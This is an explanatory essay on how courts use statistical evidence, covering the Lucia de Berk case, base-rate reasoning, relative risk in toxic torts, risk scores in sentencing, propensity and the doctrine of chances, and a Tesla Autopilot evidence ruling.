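The law psychologist Henk Elffers treated the shifts on each ward as exchangeable, meaning that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whoever was on duty and at whatever hour. On that assumption, the chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall on de Berk's shifts was about 1 in 9 million. Elffers multiplied this by 27, because any of the 27 nurses on the ward might have stood out. He then multiplied the result by the corresponding probabilities for the other two wards and got 1 in 342 million. He used the wrong number of shifts for one of those wards, ward 41, where de Berk had in fact worked three.

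The last step, multiplying the chances for the separate wards, was a mistake. A nurse with an ordinary record has about an even chance, on each ward, of seeing at least as many incidents as she did. If she has worked on twenty wards, multiplying those chances gives about one in a million, even though the only unusual thing about her is how often she changed jobs. Combining the data from the three wards and doing the calculation once gives about 1 in 3.8 million.

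The correction for 27 nurses is harder to judge. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, agree that some correction was necessary, because the incidents that raised the suspicion were also used to test it. But they see no reason to count only the nurses on the ward. Elffers could have counted every nurse in the hospital or in the Netherlands, and each choice gives a different answer. Two of the paper's four authors were witnesses for the defence, but that doesn't affect the argument.

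The assumption of exchangeable shifts made a much bigger difference. Medical specialists told Gill and colleagues that nurses are completely interchangeable when it comes to emergencies among their patients. Nursing staff told them the opposite. A nurse decides when to call a doctor, for example, and a more cautious one will have more incidents on her shifts. Gill and colleagues therefore let the underlying rate vary from nurse to nurse, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution. At the average rate, a nurse working de Berk's 201 shifts would expect 3.13 incidents, and the chance of 14 or more becomes:

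(3.13 / 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021, or about 1 in 49

They call this variation modest, which seems an understatement. Under their model, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two in three chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. They also included de Berk's own incidents in the average. If we use only the other nurses' 13 incidents in 1,533 shifts, the same formula gives about 1 in 640, which is still far more likely than 1 in 342 million. Nobody could check how much nurses really varied, because the individual records of the 26 other nurses at the children's hospital were not available (*Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk*, 2007).

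The counts were also unreliable. Investigators relied partly on the memories of staff who knew that de Berk was under suspicion. They discarded incidents outside her shifts and relabelled others without a clear reason. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) adds that some experts classed an incident as inexplicable, and so as suspicious, partly because de Berk had been there. The hospital's director didn't tell investigators that the ward had seen more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name.

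Small omissions have a large effect on a cluster like this. At the children's hospital, the record contained no incidents in the 887 shifts that de Berk did not work. If staff had forgotten to record one incident from those shifts, the probability for that ward would rise from 1 in 9 million to 1 in 1.1 million. It would be 1 in 30,000 if they had forgotten four, and 1 in 1,889 if they had forgotten eight. Elffers's correction for 27 nurses would raise that last figure to about 1 in 70.

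The appeal court said it had not relied on the statistical calculations when it convicted de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders in 2004. But it held that once the prosecution had proved one or two murders, the improbability of so many incidents on her shifts could help prove the rest. This reasoning resembles what American lawyers call the doctrine of chances. New medical evidence and years of campaigning led to a retrial, where the court acquitted her of everything in 2010.

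### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) wrote to the Lord Chancellor about the statistics in the Clark case and set up a working group in the early 2000s. That group became the RSS's Statistics and the Law Section, which produced *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* in 2022 to guide investigators and courts.

Much of the guidance is about how investigators unintentionally create a cluster. In one example, a hospital ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and annual deaths rise from 100 to 200 just after an innocent nurse joins, because the patients are sicker. If experts would normally call 10% of deaths suspicious, they will find 10 before she joined and 20 after. But if knowing about the nurse makes them call 5% of the earlier deaths suspicious and 15% of the later ones, they will find 5 and 30, a sixfold increase. Green and colleagues calculate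 a probability of about 1 in 150 that a difference this large would arise by chance, but they compare suspicious deaths with all deaths. The sixfold figure compares suspicious deaths with all patients, and on that basis the probability is around 1 in 100,000, so the biased count makes the nurse look even guiltier than they say.

In another example, a nurse is on duty for 15 of 45 shifts, and 10 of 16 suspicious deaths happen on those 15. If her presence makes no difference, the chance of a gap at least this large between her shifts and the others is 1.7%. But the shifts are not exchangeable, because she works mostly mornings, when more patients die. Allowing for this raises the chance to 38%.

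Green and colleagues recommend that investigators take advice from a panel independent of the suspect and the hospital, since managers may prefer to blame a nurse rather than staff cuts. Pathologists should decide which deaths are suspicious before they learn who was on duty. Statisticians should report the size of an effect and how improbable it would be by chance, and should explain that the second figure is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. Courts should hear from independent statisticians when an investigation has been poor.

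The guidance treats clusters as having some value. Fellow practitioners first became worried about Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered at least 15 patients, because so many of his patients were dying. Police didn't have enough evidence to charge him until they learned of altered wills, and they later found falsified medical records and evidence of lethal doses of sedatives. Green and colleagues want investigators to look for evidence like this and to treat its absence as a reason to doubt the suspicion.

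### The review of Lucy Letby's convictions

English juries convicted the neonatal nurse Lucy Letby of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven more at the Countess of Chester Hospital in 2015 and 2016. In September 2023, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) wrote to Lady Justice Thirlwall, the chair of the public inquiry into the case, about its guidance and the difficulty of interpreting clusters of hospital deaths. The RSS later had to correct a public statement that the inquiry would examine the use of statistics in trials. The inquiry was asking whether people should have raised concerns earlier, including concerns about hospital data.

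Letby's convictions stand, and judges twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the appeal court but does not decide guilt, received a preliminary application from her lawyers in February 2025. There is little public sign that the Society's guidance has figured in its review. *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application* (The Justice Gap, 2026) includes the Commission's timeline, which lists several deliveries of expert reports during 2025 but not the reports' subjects. The evidence that Henrys (2026) describes in *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*, a report for LBC, is medical and comes from an international panel of doctors who attribute the babies' deaths and collapses to natural causes and poor care.

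## Combining the record with evidence about the case itself

A puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how far evidence about the case itself should move an estimate away from the base rate. A cab hits a pedestrian at night and drives off. In the city where this happens, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests in similar light show that she identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was blue?

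The answer is 41%, though many people say 80%. Suppose the witness saw 100 cabs in the city's proportions, 15 blue and 85 green. She would correctly call 12 of the blue cabs blue and mistakenly call 17 of the green cabs blue, so she would be right 12 of the 29 times she said "blue", or 41% of the time. In odds form, multiplying the base rate of 15 to 85 by the likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, gives 60 to 85.

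A better witness would make the base rate matter less:

| Witness's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of blue if 15% of cabs are blue | Probability of blue if 50% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 41% | 80% |
| 90% | 9 | 61% | 90% |
| 95% | 19 | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | 95% | 99% |

When 15% of the cabs are blue, the witness has to be more than 85% accurate for the cab to be more likely blue than green. Whatever the witness's accuracy, the odds in the last column are 5.7 times those in the column beside it, but this hardly matters once both probabilities are close to 100%. The choice between the two base rates changes the answer by 39 percentage points with an 80% witness and by about 4 with a 99% witness.

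Choosing the right class is still a problem. The 15% is the share of blue cabs in the whole city, but the court needs the share among cabs that could have been on that street at that hour. If the blue company works mostly at night and half the cabs there were blue, 80% is the right answer after all.

### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying by a likelihood ratio is valid only if the evidence adds something that the base rate doesn't already include. Suppose 20 of 10,000 airline passengers are carrying drugs. Customs officers stop all 500 passengers who fit a profile, such as people who travel alone and pay cash, and 10 of those 500 are smugglers. Each passenger they stop has a 2% chance of carrying drugs.

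Suppose a prosecutor argues that the officers must have had a reason to stop this man. Their reason was that he fit the profile. Half of all smugglers fit it, compared with 4.9% of other passengers, so fitting it has a likelihood ratio of about 10. That raises the chance that he is a smuggler from 0.2%, the rate among all passengers, to 2%. Someone who starts from 2% and multiplies the odds by 10 again because of the stop counts the profile twice and gets 17%.

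One can test for this mistake by imagining two people in the class, one guilty and one innocent, and asking whether the guilty one was more likely to produce the evidence. Officers would have stopped both passengers, so the stop has a ratio of 1. But if the man's hands were shaking, which happens to 30% of smugglers who fit the profile and 6% of innocent people who fit it, the ratio is 5 and the probability that he is a smuggler rises to 9%. The experts who classed incidents as suspicious partly because Lucia de Berk had been on duty would have failed this test, because her presence would have influenced them in the same way whether she was guilty or innocent.

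The test also works for two pieces of case-specific evidence. If a second witness with 80% accuracy independently says that the cab was blue, the probability rises from 41% to 74%. If he is only repeating what he heard from the first witness, it stays at 41%. In an intermediate case, he might agree with the first witness 90% of the time when she is right and 50% of the time when she is wrong, perhaps because they were standing in the same bad light. His evidence then has a ratio of 90/50, or 1.8, which raises the probability to 56%.

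### From a relative risk to one person's illness

In a toxic tort case, a claimant sues over an illness they blame on a chemical or drug. *Differential Etiology*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, describes the two things the claimant must prove. General causation means the exposure can cause the illness in people, and the evidence for it comes from toxicology, genetics and studies of groups. Specific causation means the exposure, rather than something else, more likely than not caused this claimant's illness.

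Epidemiologists measure the effect on a group by the *relative risk* (RR), which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 people develop leukaemia by the age of 75, but 15 in every 1,000 do so if they have worked with a certain solvent. The relative risk is 1.5. If the groups are otherwise alike, it seems that 10 of the 15 would have become ill anyway and that the solvent caused the other five. Nobody can tell which five, so the chance that the solvent caused any particular worker's leukaemia is 5/15, or 33%. If *R*₁ is the risk with exposure and *R*₀ the risk without it:

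probability of causation = (*R*₁ − *R*₀) / *R*₁ = 1 − 1/RR

A relative risk of 2 gives exactly 50%, so anything above 2 seems to meet the civil standard of "more likely than not".

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit adopted this reasoning in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, after the US Supreme Court sent the case back. Two families blamed their children's limb defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Judge Alex Kozinski held that the families had to show the drug had more than doubled the risk, and they lost. He accepted in a footnote that a relative risk below 2 could be enough with other evidence about a particular claimant.

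Such evidence can make a large difference. Suppose that 6 of the 10 background cases of leukaemia result from earlier chemotherapy, which our worker never had. Removing those six from both groups leaves 4 cases without the solvent and 9 with it. The relative risk for people like him is then 2.25, and the probability that the solvent caused his illness is 5/9, or 56%. Lawyers call this process of ruling out other causes differential etiology. It would involve double counting if the study had already excluded people who had had chemotherapy. The original relative risk of 1.5 would then already apply to people like him, and his medical history would not change it.

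A more basic objection is that the formula counts only extra cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins proved in the late 1980s that this can understate the probability of causation. To see why, suppose the study also recorded the age at which people became ill:

| Age at onset | Cases per 1,000 unexposed people | Cases per 1,000 exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 5 |
| 60 | 5 | 5 |
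| 70 | 5 | 5 |

The solvent may have caused the five cases at age 50 and had no effect on anyone else, in which case it caused 5 of the 15, as the formula implies. Or it may have made everyone's leukaemia start ten years early. Without it, the people who became ill at 50, 60 and 70 would have become ill at 60, 70 and 80, the last group after the study ended. The solvent would then have harmed all 15, and the probability of causation would be 100%.

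Both explanations predict the same table, with a relative risk of 1.5, so a larger study of the same kind could not distinguish them. If the study is sound, the formula gives the lowest probability of causation that fits the data, which is 33%. Finding out how much higher the true probability is requires knowing how the solvent causes leukaemia. A relative risk above 2 is therefore good evidence for the claimant, but one below 2 does not show that the product probably wasn't the cause. The claimant still has the burden of proof, and showing only that the probability lies between 33% and 100% does not meet it.

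Some lawyers reject the inference from group to individual. Taruffo, in *Notes About Statistical Evidence*, argues that an epidemiological frequency gives no information about the probability of causation in a single case. If A leads to B 95% of the time, he would not say that there is a 95% probability that A caused B in this case, only that a judge may reasonably act as if it were highly probable. This distinction seems to make no difference to the claimant, who wins either way. Taruffo's more useful point is that sometimes the risk itself is what must be proved, for example when the authorities penalise a factory for failing to protect people from pollution. The group figure can then prove the case directly, because nobody needs to identify who became ill as a result. Whether a group figure alone should ever be enough to prove that a defendant harmed a particular person is a separate dispute.

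### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Judges also apply group figures to individuals when they decide on bail or a sentence, but here they want to know what the person will do. A risk score assigns points for features such as age and previous offences, and uses them to put the person in a category. The forecast is the rate at which earlier people in that category were known to have reoffended. This can differ from the rate at which they actually reoffended, because arrest records partly reflect where the police were looking.

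The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a police officer. COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the program's maker kept its formula secret. He also argued that he had a right to a sentence based on his own case rather than on a group.

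The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. The judge may consider it when deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the determining factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. The report that contains the score must also warn the judge about the score's weaknesses, including that such scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.

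A judge may find it difficult to identify reasons that are independent of the score. Loomis's judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision) and his COMPAS risk scores. COMPAS already takes account of criminal history. A judge can properly treat past offences as a reason for a heavier punishment, but if he also treats them as further evidence of future risk, he is counting them twice, unless people with that history reoffend more often than others with the same score.

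The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so *Loomis* binds only the courts of Wisconsin. The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. In effect, the Act requires case-specific evidence before anyone uses the score. But it regulates only machine-based systems, so it doesn't apply to a questionnaire that a psychologist scores by hand.

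### Whether a risk score can describe an individual

The warning about groups and individuals resembles an argument that statisticians had already debated for years. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007), in *Authors' reply*, object that courts use scores built from group data to make life-and-death decisions about individuals. In the paper they were defending, they examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), a 12-item test that sorts violent offenders into nine categories. In category 5, 35% of 116 people committed another violent act. Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of 27% to 44% for that rate. Hart and his co-authors then replaced 116 with 1 in the formula and got a range of 3% to 91% for an individual. They concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

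They illustrated the method with a deck of cards, in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. For a single deal, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to 99% for the chance of winning. But that chance is known to be exactly 75%, because a quarter of the cards are diamonds. The player is uncertain about which card will come up, and the calculation misrepresents this as uncertainty about the odds.

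Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that the calculation requires observing that 35% of a single offender reoffended, which is impossible. They also argue that no correct formula could replace it. Suppose everyone in a category has a 60% chance of reoffending, or instead that 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. These are very different claims about individuals. But if researchers follow two people chosen at random, either claim gives a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. The two claims also give matching probabilities for any larger random sample, as long as each person is observed only once.

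To tell the two situations apart, researchers would need to see the same people face the same risk repeatedly. They can do this with migraines or epileptic seizures, because a patient who has had forty attacks has a record of their own. They can't do it with violence, because repeatedly releasing someone to see what happens is neither possible nor desirable. Without data on a person, an interval for that person's truly individual risk does not exist, which is different from its being very wide. Imrey and Dawid call the output of a risk score *individualized*, meaning it is the rate for a group chosen to resemble the person.

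They also recalculate the ranges for the groups. Hart and his co-authors had treated each category separately, but reoffending rises steadily from one VRAG category to the next, so the neighbouring categories also provide information. A model that uses this trend, called a logistic regression, gives narrower ranges:

| VRAG category | People | Share who reoffended | Range for the category alone | Supposed range for an individual | Range using the trend |
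|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 8% | 4–17% | 0–82% | 5–10% |
| 5 | 116 | 35% | 27–44% | 3–91% | 27–35% |
| 8 | 29 | 76% | 58–88% | 12–99% | 66–80% |

The narrower ranges depend on the trend having the shape the model assumes. This looks doubtful for the lowest scores on the Static-99, a test for sex offenders that Imrey and Dawid analyze in the same way. Of the people who scored 0, 13% reoffended, which is above the model's range of 5% to 10%. Of those who scored 1, 7% reoffended, which is below the model's range of 9% to 14%. Chance may explain these differences, but a court that relied on the model would rank the two groups in the opposite order to their records.

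Imrey and Dawid are right on the main point, and the argument about individual intervals gives no reason to reject risk scores. It would rule out clinical judgement too, since a psychiatrist cannot observe an individual's true risk either. A score can separate groups with different rates of reoffending, and the consequences of acting on it are easy to calculate. Of the 618 people in the VRAG data, 192 committed another violent act. Detaining everyone in categories 8 and 9 would have meant holding 38 people, 31 of whom reoffended, and would have missed the other 161. Detaining everyone in category 5 or above would have held 155 of the 192, along with 169 people who did not reoffend. A judge cannot determine from the data which of these policies is fair.

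Several other objections still hold. Scores can build discrimination into a formula, and they can become outdated as rates of violence change. Imrey and Dawid cite a 2012 review that found mixed results for tools of this kind, and a 2013 study that found signs of bias in evaluations by the tools' own developers. Two good tools can also give different results for the same person. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes a comparison of three validated scores for heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. If a defendant's risk category depends on which tool the county bought, that is a stronger objection than the width of an interval.

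A judge may also know something the score leaves out. If an offender in category 5 has since become paralysed, 35% is no longer a sensible estimate for him. But most adjustments are less obvious, and in many fields statistical predictions have done at least as well as expert judgement. Researchers would have to measure whether judges improve on a score when they depart from it.

### General patterns and opinions about one case

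An expert can tell a court what research shows in general, or what it implies about a particular person in the case. *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin, 2014) calls the first *framework evidence* and the second *diagnostic evidence*. For example, testimony that witnesses often make mistakes when the criminal has a gun is framework evidence, while testimony that this witness picked the wrong man is diagnostic evidence. Diagnostic evidence is admissible only if the framework behind it is, but a court can accept the framework and still doubt that anyone can apply it to a single case.

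Nearly all eyewitness researchers say they cannot judge whether a particular identification is accurate. Many courts accept this and let them describe the research without commenting on the witness. But in 2007 a North Carolina appeals court approved the exclusion of an expert partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses or visited the crime scene. The court was faulting him for not giving the kind of opinion that his field considers unsupported.

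Courts are often more generous to experts who claim more. Faigman and colleagues note that specialists in firearms, fingerprints and bite marks have very often testified that a mark could have come from only one gun, finger or set of teeth in the world. DNA analysts, whose method is much more powerful, only say how often a match would occur by chance. This seems to be because judges follow the habits of each profession. For example, courts let doctors diagnose individuals on the witness stand because doctors do so every day in their work.

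Toxic tort cases are an exception, because courts there explicitly require evidence of both general and specific causation. The Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* ruling told judges to examine the methods behind expert evidence. Faigman and colleagues searched federal decisions and found 17 that discussed the distinction between general and specific causation before the ruling and 512 after it. But once a claimant has proved general causation, judges have usually been lenient about the opinion that the exposure caused this particular illness. A brief in the *G2i Knowledge Brief* series (2017), from the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, recommends separately assessing an expert's ability to give each kind of evidence. The federal rules on expert evidence do not apply to bail and sentencing hearings, so a judge there can use a risk score without making either assessment.

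The drawback of limiting experts to the general pattern is that jurors must combine it with the rest of the evidence themselves. In the cab problem, a framework expert could tell the jury about the 15% and the 80%, and many jurors would then conclude that the cab was probably blue. Faigman and colleagues think jurors can manage this step with eyewitness research but may struggle with several kinds of study in a toxic tort case. As a compromise, an expert could show jurors how the answer changes with their view of the witness, as the first table in this section does, without giving an opinion about her. In *R v Adams*, an English rape case from the 1990s, a defence expert taught the jury to use Bayes' rule in much this way. The Court of Appeal disapproved, holding that the method would draw jurors into needless theory and complexity.

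## When courts admit evidence of earlier similar events

Jurors can weigh a record with the other evidence only if the judge admits it. Courts are strictest about a person's own past, because a jury might convict someone of a burglary just because he had committed others. They worry less about products, because a jury may fairly conclude that a machine tends to fail. But they still ask whether the earlier failures were similar enough to the present one to be useful evidence.

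### A defendant's past in American courts

American law bars prosecutors from arguing that a defendant probably committed a crime because he committed similar ones before. Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence still lets them use earlier crimes for other purposes, such as showing motive, plan, knowledge, identity or the absence of an accident. If a defendant with two burglary convictions is on trial for killing a man who saw him commit one of the burglaries, that burglary is evidence of motive. If he is on trial for another burglary, and the burglar defeated a rare type of alarm that he had defeated before, the earlier burglary helps to identify him. Since 2020, prosecutors have had to explain in writing before trial what purpose the evidence has and how it serves that purpose.

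The US Supreme Court objects to the banned inference because of its effect on jurors, not because it is illogical. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that character evidence weighs too much with jurors and may "so overpersuade them as to prejudge one with a bad general record".

Even when evidence has a permitted purpose, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value as proof. All good evidence against a defendant damages his case, so "unfair" must mean something narrower. In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), Justice David Souter described two ways jurors can misuse an earlier crime. They may treat it as raising the odds that the defendant committed this one, or convict him as a precaution "even if he should happen to be innocent momentarily".

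The second misuse lowers the standard of proof. Jurors who think a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal need a probability of guilt above 90% to convict. If they think it is only three times as bad when the innocent defendant has a record of violence, they need a probability above only 75%. They could estimate the probability correctly and still convict him on weaker evidence than they would require for other defendants.

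Johnny Lynn Old Chief was on trial for possessing a gun as a convicted felon, among other charges. His earlier conviction was for a serious assault. He offered to admit that he was a felon if the jury was not told what the earlier crime was, but the prosecutor refused. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the trial judge should have made the prosecutor accept, because the admission proved the same point with less risk of prejudicing the jury.

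In American trials, evidence of an earlier act can be admitted even if the act never led to a conviction. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge may admit such evidence if a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the defendant committed the act. Two years later, in *Dowling v. United States*, the Court allowed prosecutors to use testimony about a home invasion even though a jury had acquitted the defendant of it. The acquittal meant only that the first jury had a reasonable doubt, and the standard for admitting the evidence was lower.

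Congress made an exception to the propensity ban in 1994. In a trial for sexual assault, Rule 413 lets the jury hear about the defendant's other sexual assaults and consider them on any relevant question, including whether he is the sort of person who commits them. Rule 414 does the same for child molestation, and Rule 415 extends both to civil cases. Supporters argued that these cases often come down to one person's word against another's. The federal judiciary's advisory committee opposed the change almost unanimously.

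Appeal courts have held that Rule 403 still applies to this evidence. In *United States v. Guardia* (1998), a gynaecologist was charged with abusing patients during examinations, and the trial judge excluded testimony from four other women who said he had abused them in the same way. The jury would have needed expert evidence about whether each examination was medically proper, and the judge thought this would confuse them. The Tenth Circuit upheld the decision.

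### Propensity in English courts

English law now lets prosecutors argue openly, under certain conditions, that a defendant has a propensity to commit crimes of the kind charged. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 sets out seven "gateways" for admitting evidence of a defendant's bad character. One covers evidence relevant to an important matter in dispute between prosecution and defence, which can include that propensity. The judge must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair.

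In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal told judges to ask three questions about a defendant's previous convictions:

1. Do they establish a propensity to commit offences of this kind?
2. Does that propensity make it more likely that he committed this one?
3. Would it be unjust to rely on them, or would admitting them make the trial unfair?

Nicholas Hanson pleaded guilty to stealing cash from a bedroom above a pub after the judge ruled that the jury could hear about his criminal record. The Court of Appeal accepted that his earlier burglaries and thefts from homes could show a relevant propensity. It was not satisfied that his convictions for handling stolen goods and taking vehicles could do so, although the law placed them in the same broad category. The judge had to consider what Hanson had done in the earlier offences, not only their legal category.

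The court set no minimum number of convictions, but said that one would often be too few. A single conviction for shoplifting does not show a propensity to steal, but one for starting a fire may be enough in an arson case, because so few people start fires. This is sensible as a matter of probability, since a past act raises the odds of guilt more when it is rare among other people who might have committed the crime. The court also warned prosecutors not to use convictions to prop up a weak case, and said that judges should tell jurors not to convict mainly because of them.

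The practical difference from American law can be small. An American prosecutor may get the same two burglaries admitted as proof of "intent" or "knowledge", and the judge will then tell the jurors not to infer that the defendant is prone to burglary. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this instruction is hard to follow. The English approach lets the lawyers argue in front of the jury about how strong the propensity is, with the drawback that more juries hear about more convictions.

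### The drowned brides and the doctrine of chances

Sometimes no single earlier event looks like a crime, and the suspicion comes from how many there were. In July 1912, Bessie Mundy drowned in a bath in Herne Bay, days after making a will in favour of her husband, George Joseph Smith. An inquest ruled her death a misadventure. Smith then married Alice Burnham, who drowned in a bath in Blackpool in December 1913, and Margaret Lofty, who drowned in a bath in London in December 1914, the day after the wedding. Both women had insured their lives. Smith already had a wife when he married these women. The police began to investigate after people who knew about Burnham's death read a newspaper report of Lofty's.

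Prosecutors tried Smith in 1915 for murdering only Mundy, but the judge let the jury hear about the other two deaths. The jury convicted him, and in *R v Smith* the Court of Criminal Appeal held that the evidence was admissible because it helped to show whether Mundy's death was an accident or part of a design. The other two deaths happened after Mundy's, but this did not affect the reasoning, because later deaths can help to show that just as earlier ones can.

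Courts may admit evidence of earlier similar events under what lawyers call the *doctrine of chances*. One wife may drown in the bath by accident, but three drownings in the same man's short marriages are so improbable as accidents that a jury may conclude that at least some of them were not accidental.

In *United States v. Woods* (1973), Martha Woods was on trial for murdering Paul, an eight-month-old boy she was planning to adopt. He had repeatedly stopped breathing and turned blue while in her care. A pathologist testified that he was 75% sure somebody had smothered Paul and thought there was a 25% chance of an undiagnosed illness. His testimony alone could not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But over about 25 years, nine children in Woods's care had suffered at least 20 such episodes, and seven children had died. Only some of the children were her own, so an inherited illness was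 a poor explanation for all the cases.

The Fourth Circuit upheld her conviction. It acknowledged that the evidence about any one child alone would not have proved a crime, but thought the chance that all these events were natural was too remote to accept. The pathologist's 75% is odds of 3 to 1. If a jury required a probability above 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, the history of the other children would have had to have a likelihood ratio of only a little over 3, provided that the pathologist had not already taken that history into account.

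### Whether the doctrine avoids the propensity inference

Edward Imwinkelried, an American scholar of evidence, has argued in a series of articles that the doctrine of chances does not break the propensity rule. That rule forbids jurors to infer bad character from something the defendant did, and then infer that he acted on that character again. Under the doctrine of chances, jurors ask how likely it is that so many similar events would happen innocently, which they can answer without an opinion of the defendant's character. Imwinkelried would admit the evidence only if the events are similar to one another, if there are more of them than an ordinary person would experience, and if the defendant really disputes that a crime took place.

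Critics, including the evidence scholars Paul Rothstein and Andrew Morris, reply that jurors still have to make the propensity inference. The improbability of three accidents may show that something was wrong, but to conclude that *Mundy's* death was murder, jurors have to assume that a man who drowns one wife is more likely than other men to drown another.

A calculation with invented numbers supports the critics. Suppose one wife in 100,000 drowns in the bath by accident and one in 10 million drowns there at her husband's hands. First suppose murder doesn't depend on the husband's character or plans, so a man who has drowned one wife is no more likely than anyone else to drown the next. Now suppose instead that one husband in 10 million drowns every wife he marries and the others never drown any.

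| Wives who drowned | Chance the first was murder, if husbands do not differ | Chance the first was murder, if a few husbands always kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 1% | almost 100% |

In the middle column, the other deaths make no difference. Three accidental drownings would be very unlikely, but so would three unconnected murders, and the chance that at least one of the three deaths was murder is only about 3%. The other deaths become strong evidence in the last column, where we assume that whatever made the husband kill once is still there the next time.

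The critics are right that the doctrine relies on something persisting from one event to the next, but that need not be character in the usual sense. Smith may have had a scheme to make money from marriage, and Rule 404(b) allows proof of a plan. The same reasoning would lead us to suspect the water heater if three tenants had died in the same bathroom. Imwinkelried's version also has a practical merit, because jurors who do not yet know whether the earlier deaths were crimes have less reason to want to punish the defendant for them.

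The doctrine can lead to wrongful convictions when the innocent explanation is more likely than it looks, as it did for Sally Clark and Lucia de Berk. The inference in *Smith* depends on how often the new wives of men like Smith drown. Nobody at the trial had a figure, but such drownings were obviously rare enough. In other cases the rate is often harder to judge. The Utah Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *State v. Verde* (2012), with conditions similar to Imwinkelried's, and abandoned it in *State v. Green* (2023) because it had caused too much confusion.

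### Accidents with the same product

Rule 404 is about people's character, so it doesn't stop a jury from concluding that a design tends to fail. American courts use a separate test, *substantial similarity*, to decide whether to admit evidence of other accidents. The litigation over a fatal crash in Florida shows in unusual detail how a judge applies this test.

Tesla's Autopilot could steer a car and control its speed, but the driver had to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in his 2019 Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her date, Dillon Angulo.

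McGee had made several mistakes. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the instructions warned drivers not to use Autopilot on roads with stop signs or cross traffic, and he had pressed the accelerator to go faster than the 45-mile-an-hour limit. Autopilot had also locked him out for inattention 23 times in three months, including once on that drive, but he could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" and denied that Autopilot had anything to do with the crash.

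Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, and because it did too little to keep them attentive and did not warn McGee about what was ahead. They wanted the jury to hear about many other crashes. Tesla wanted to exclude every crash in which the car had different Autopilot hardware or software from McGee's.

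Judge Beth Bloom could not decide, because she knew too little about the other crashes. In an order of 30 June 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, she gave the plaintiffs a week to supply eight things for each one:

1. the year and model of the car
2. the date
3. any differences between its Autopilot and McGee's
4. whether Autopilot was on
5. the type of collision
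6. the alleged defect
7. a way of proving the accident without hearsay (second-hand statements)
8. anything else that would help to show whether it was similar

Tesla proposed a reference class of cars with identical hardware and software. This would have been the narrowest class, and it might have been almost empty because Tesla updated the software so often.

The same order applies the permitted-purpose rule in a civil case. Tesla wanted to present evidence of Angulo's earlier drug problems and incomplete rehabilitation. Judge Bloom allowed it as another possible explanation for the anxiety and depression that Angulo attributed to the crash, but not as evidence of his character.

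### Three crashes that were similar enough

The plaintiffs gave details of three crashes and general descriptions of 229 others. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), dated 13 July, Judge Bloom applied the test used in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. Whoever wants to use an earlier accident must show that:

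- it was substantially similar to the present one
- it was not too remote in time
- its value as evidence outweighs any potential prejudice or confusion.

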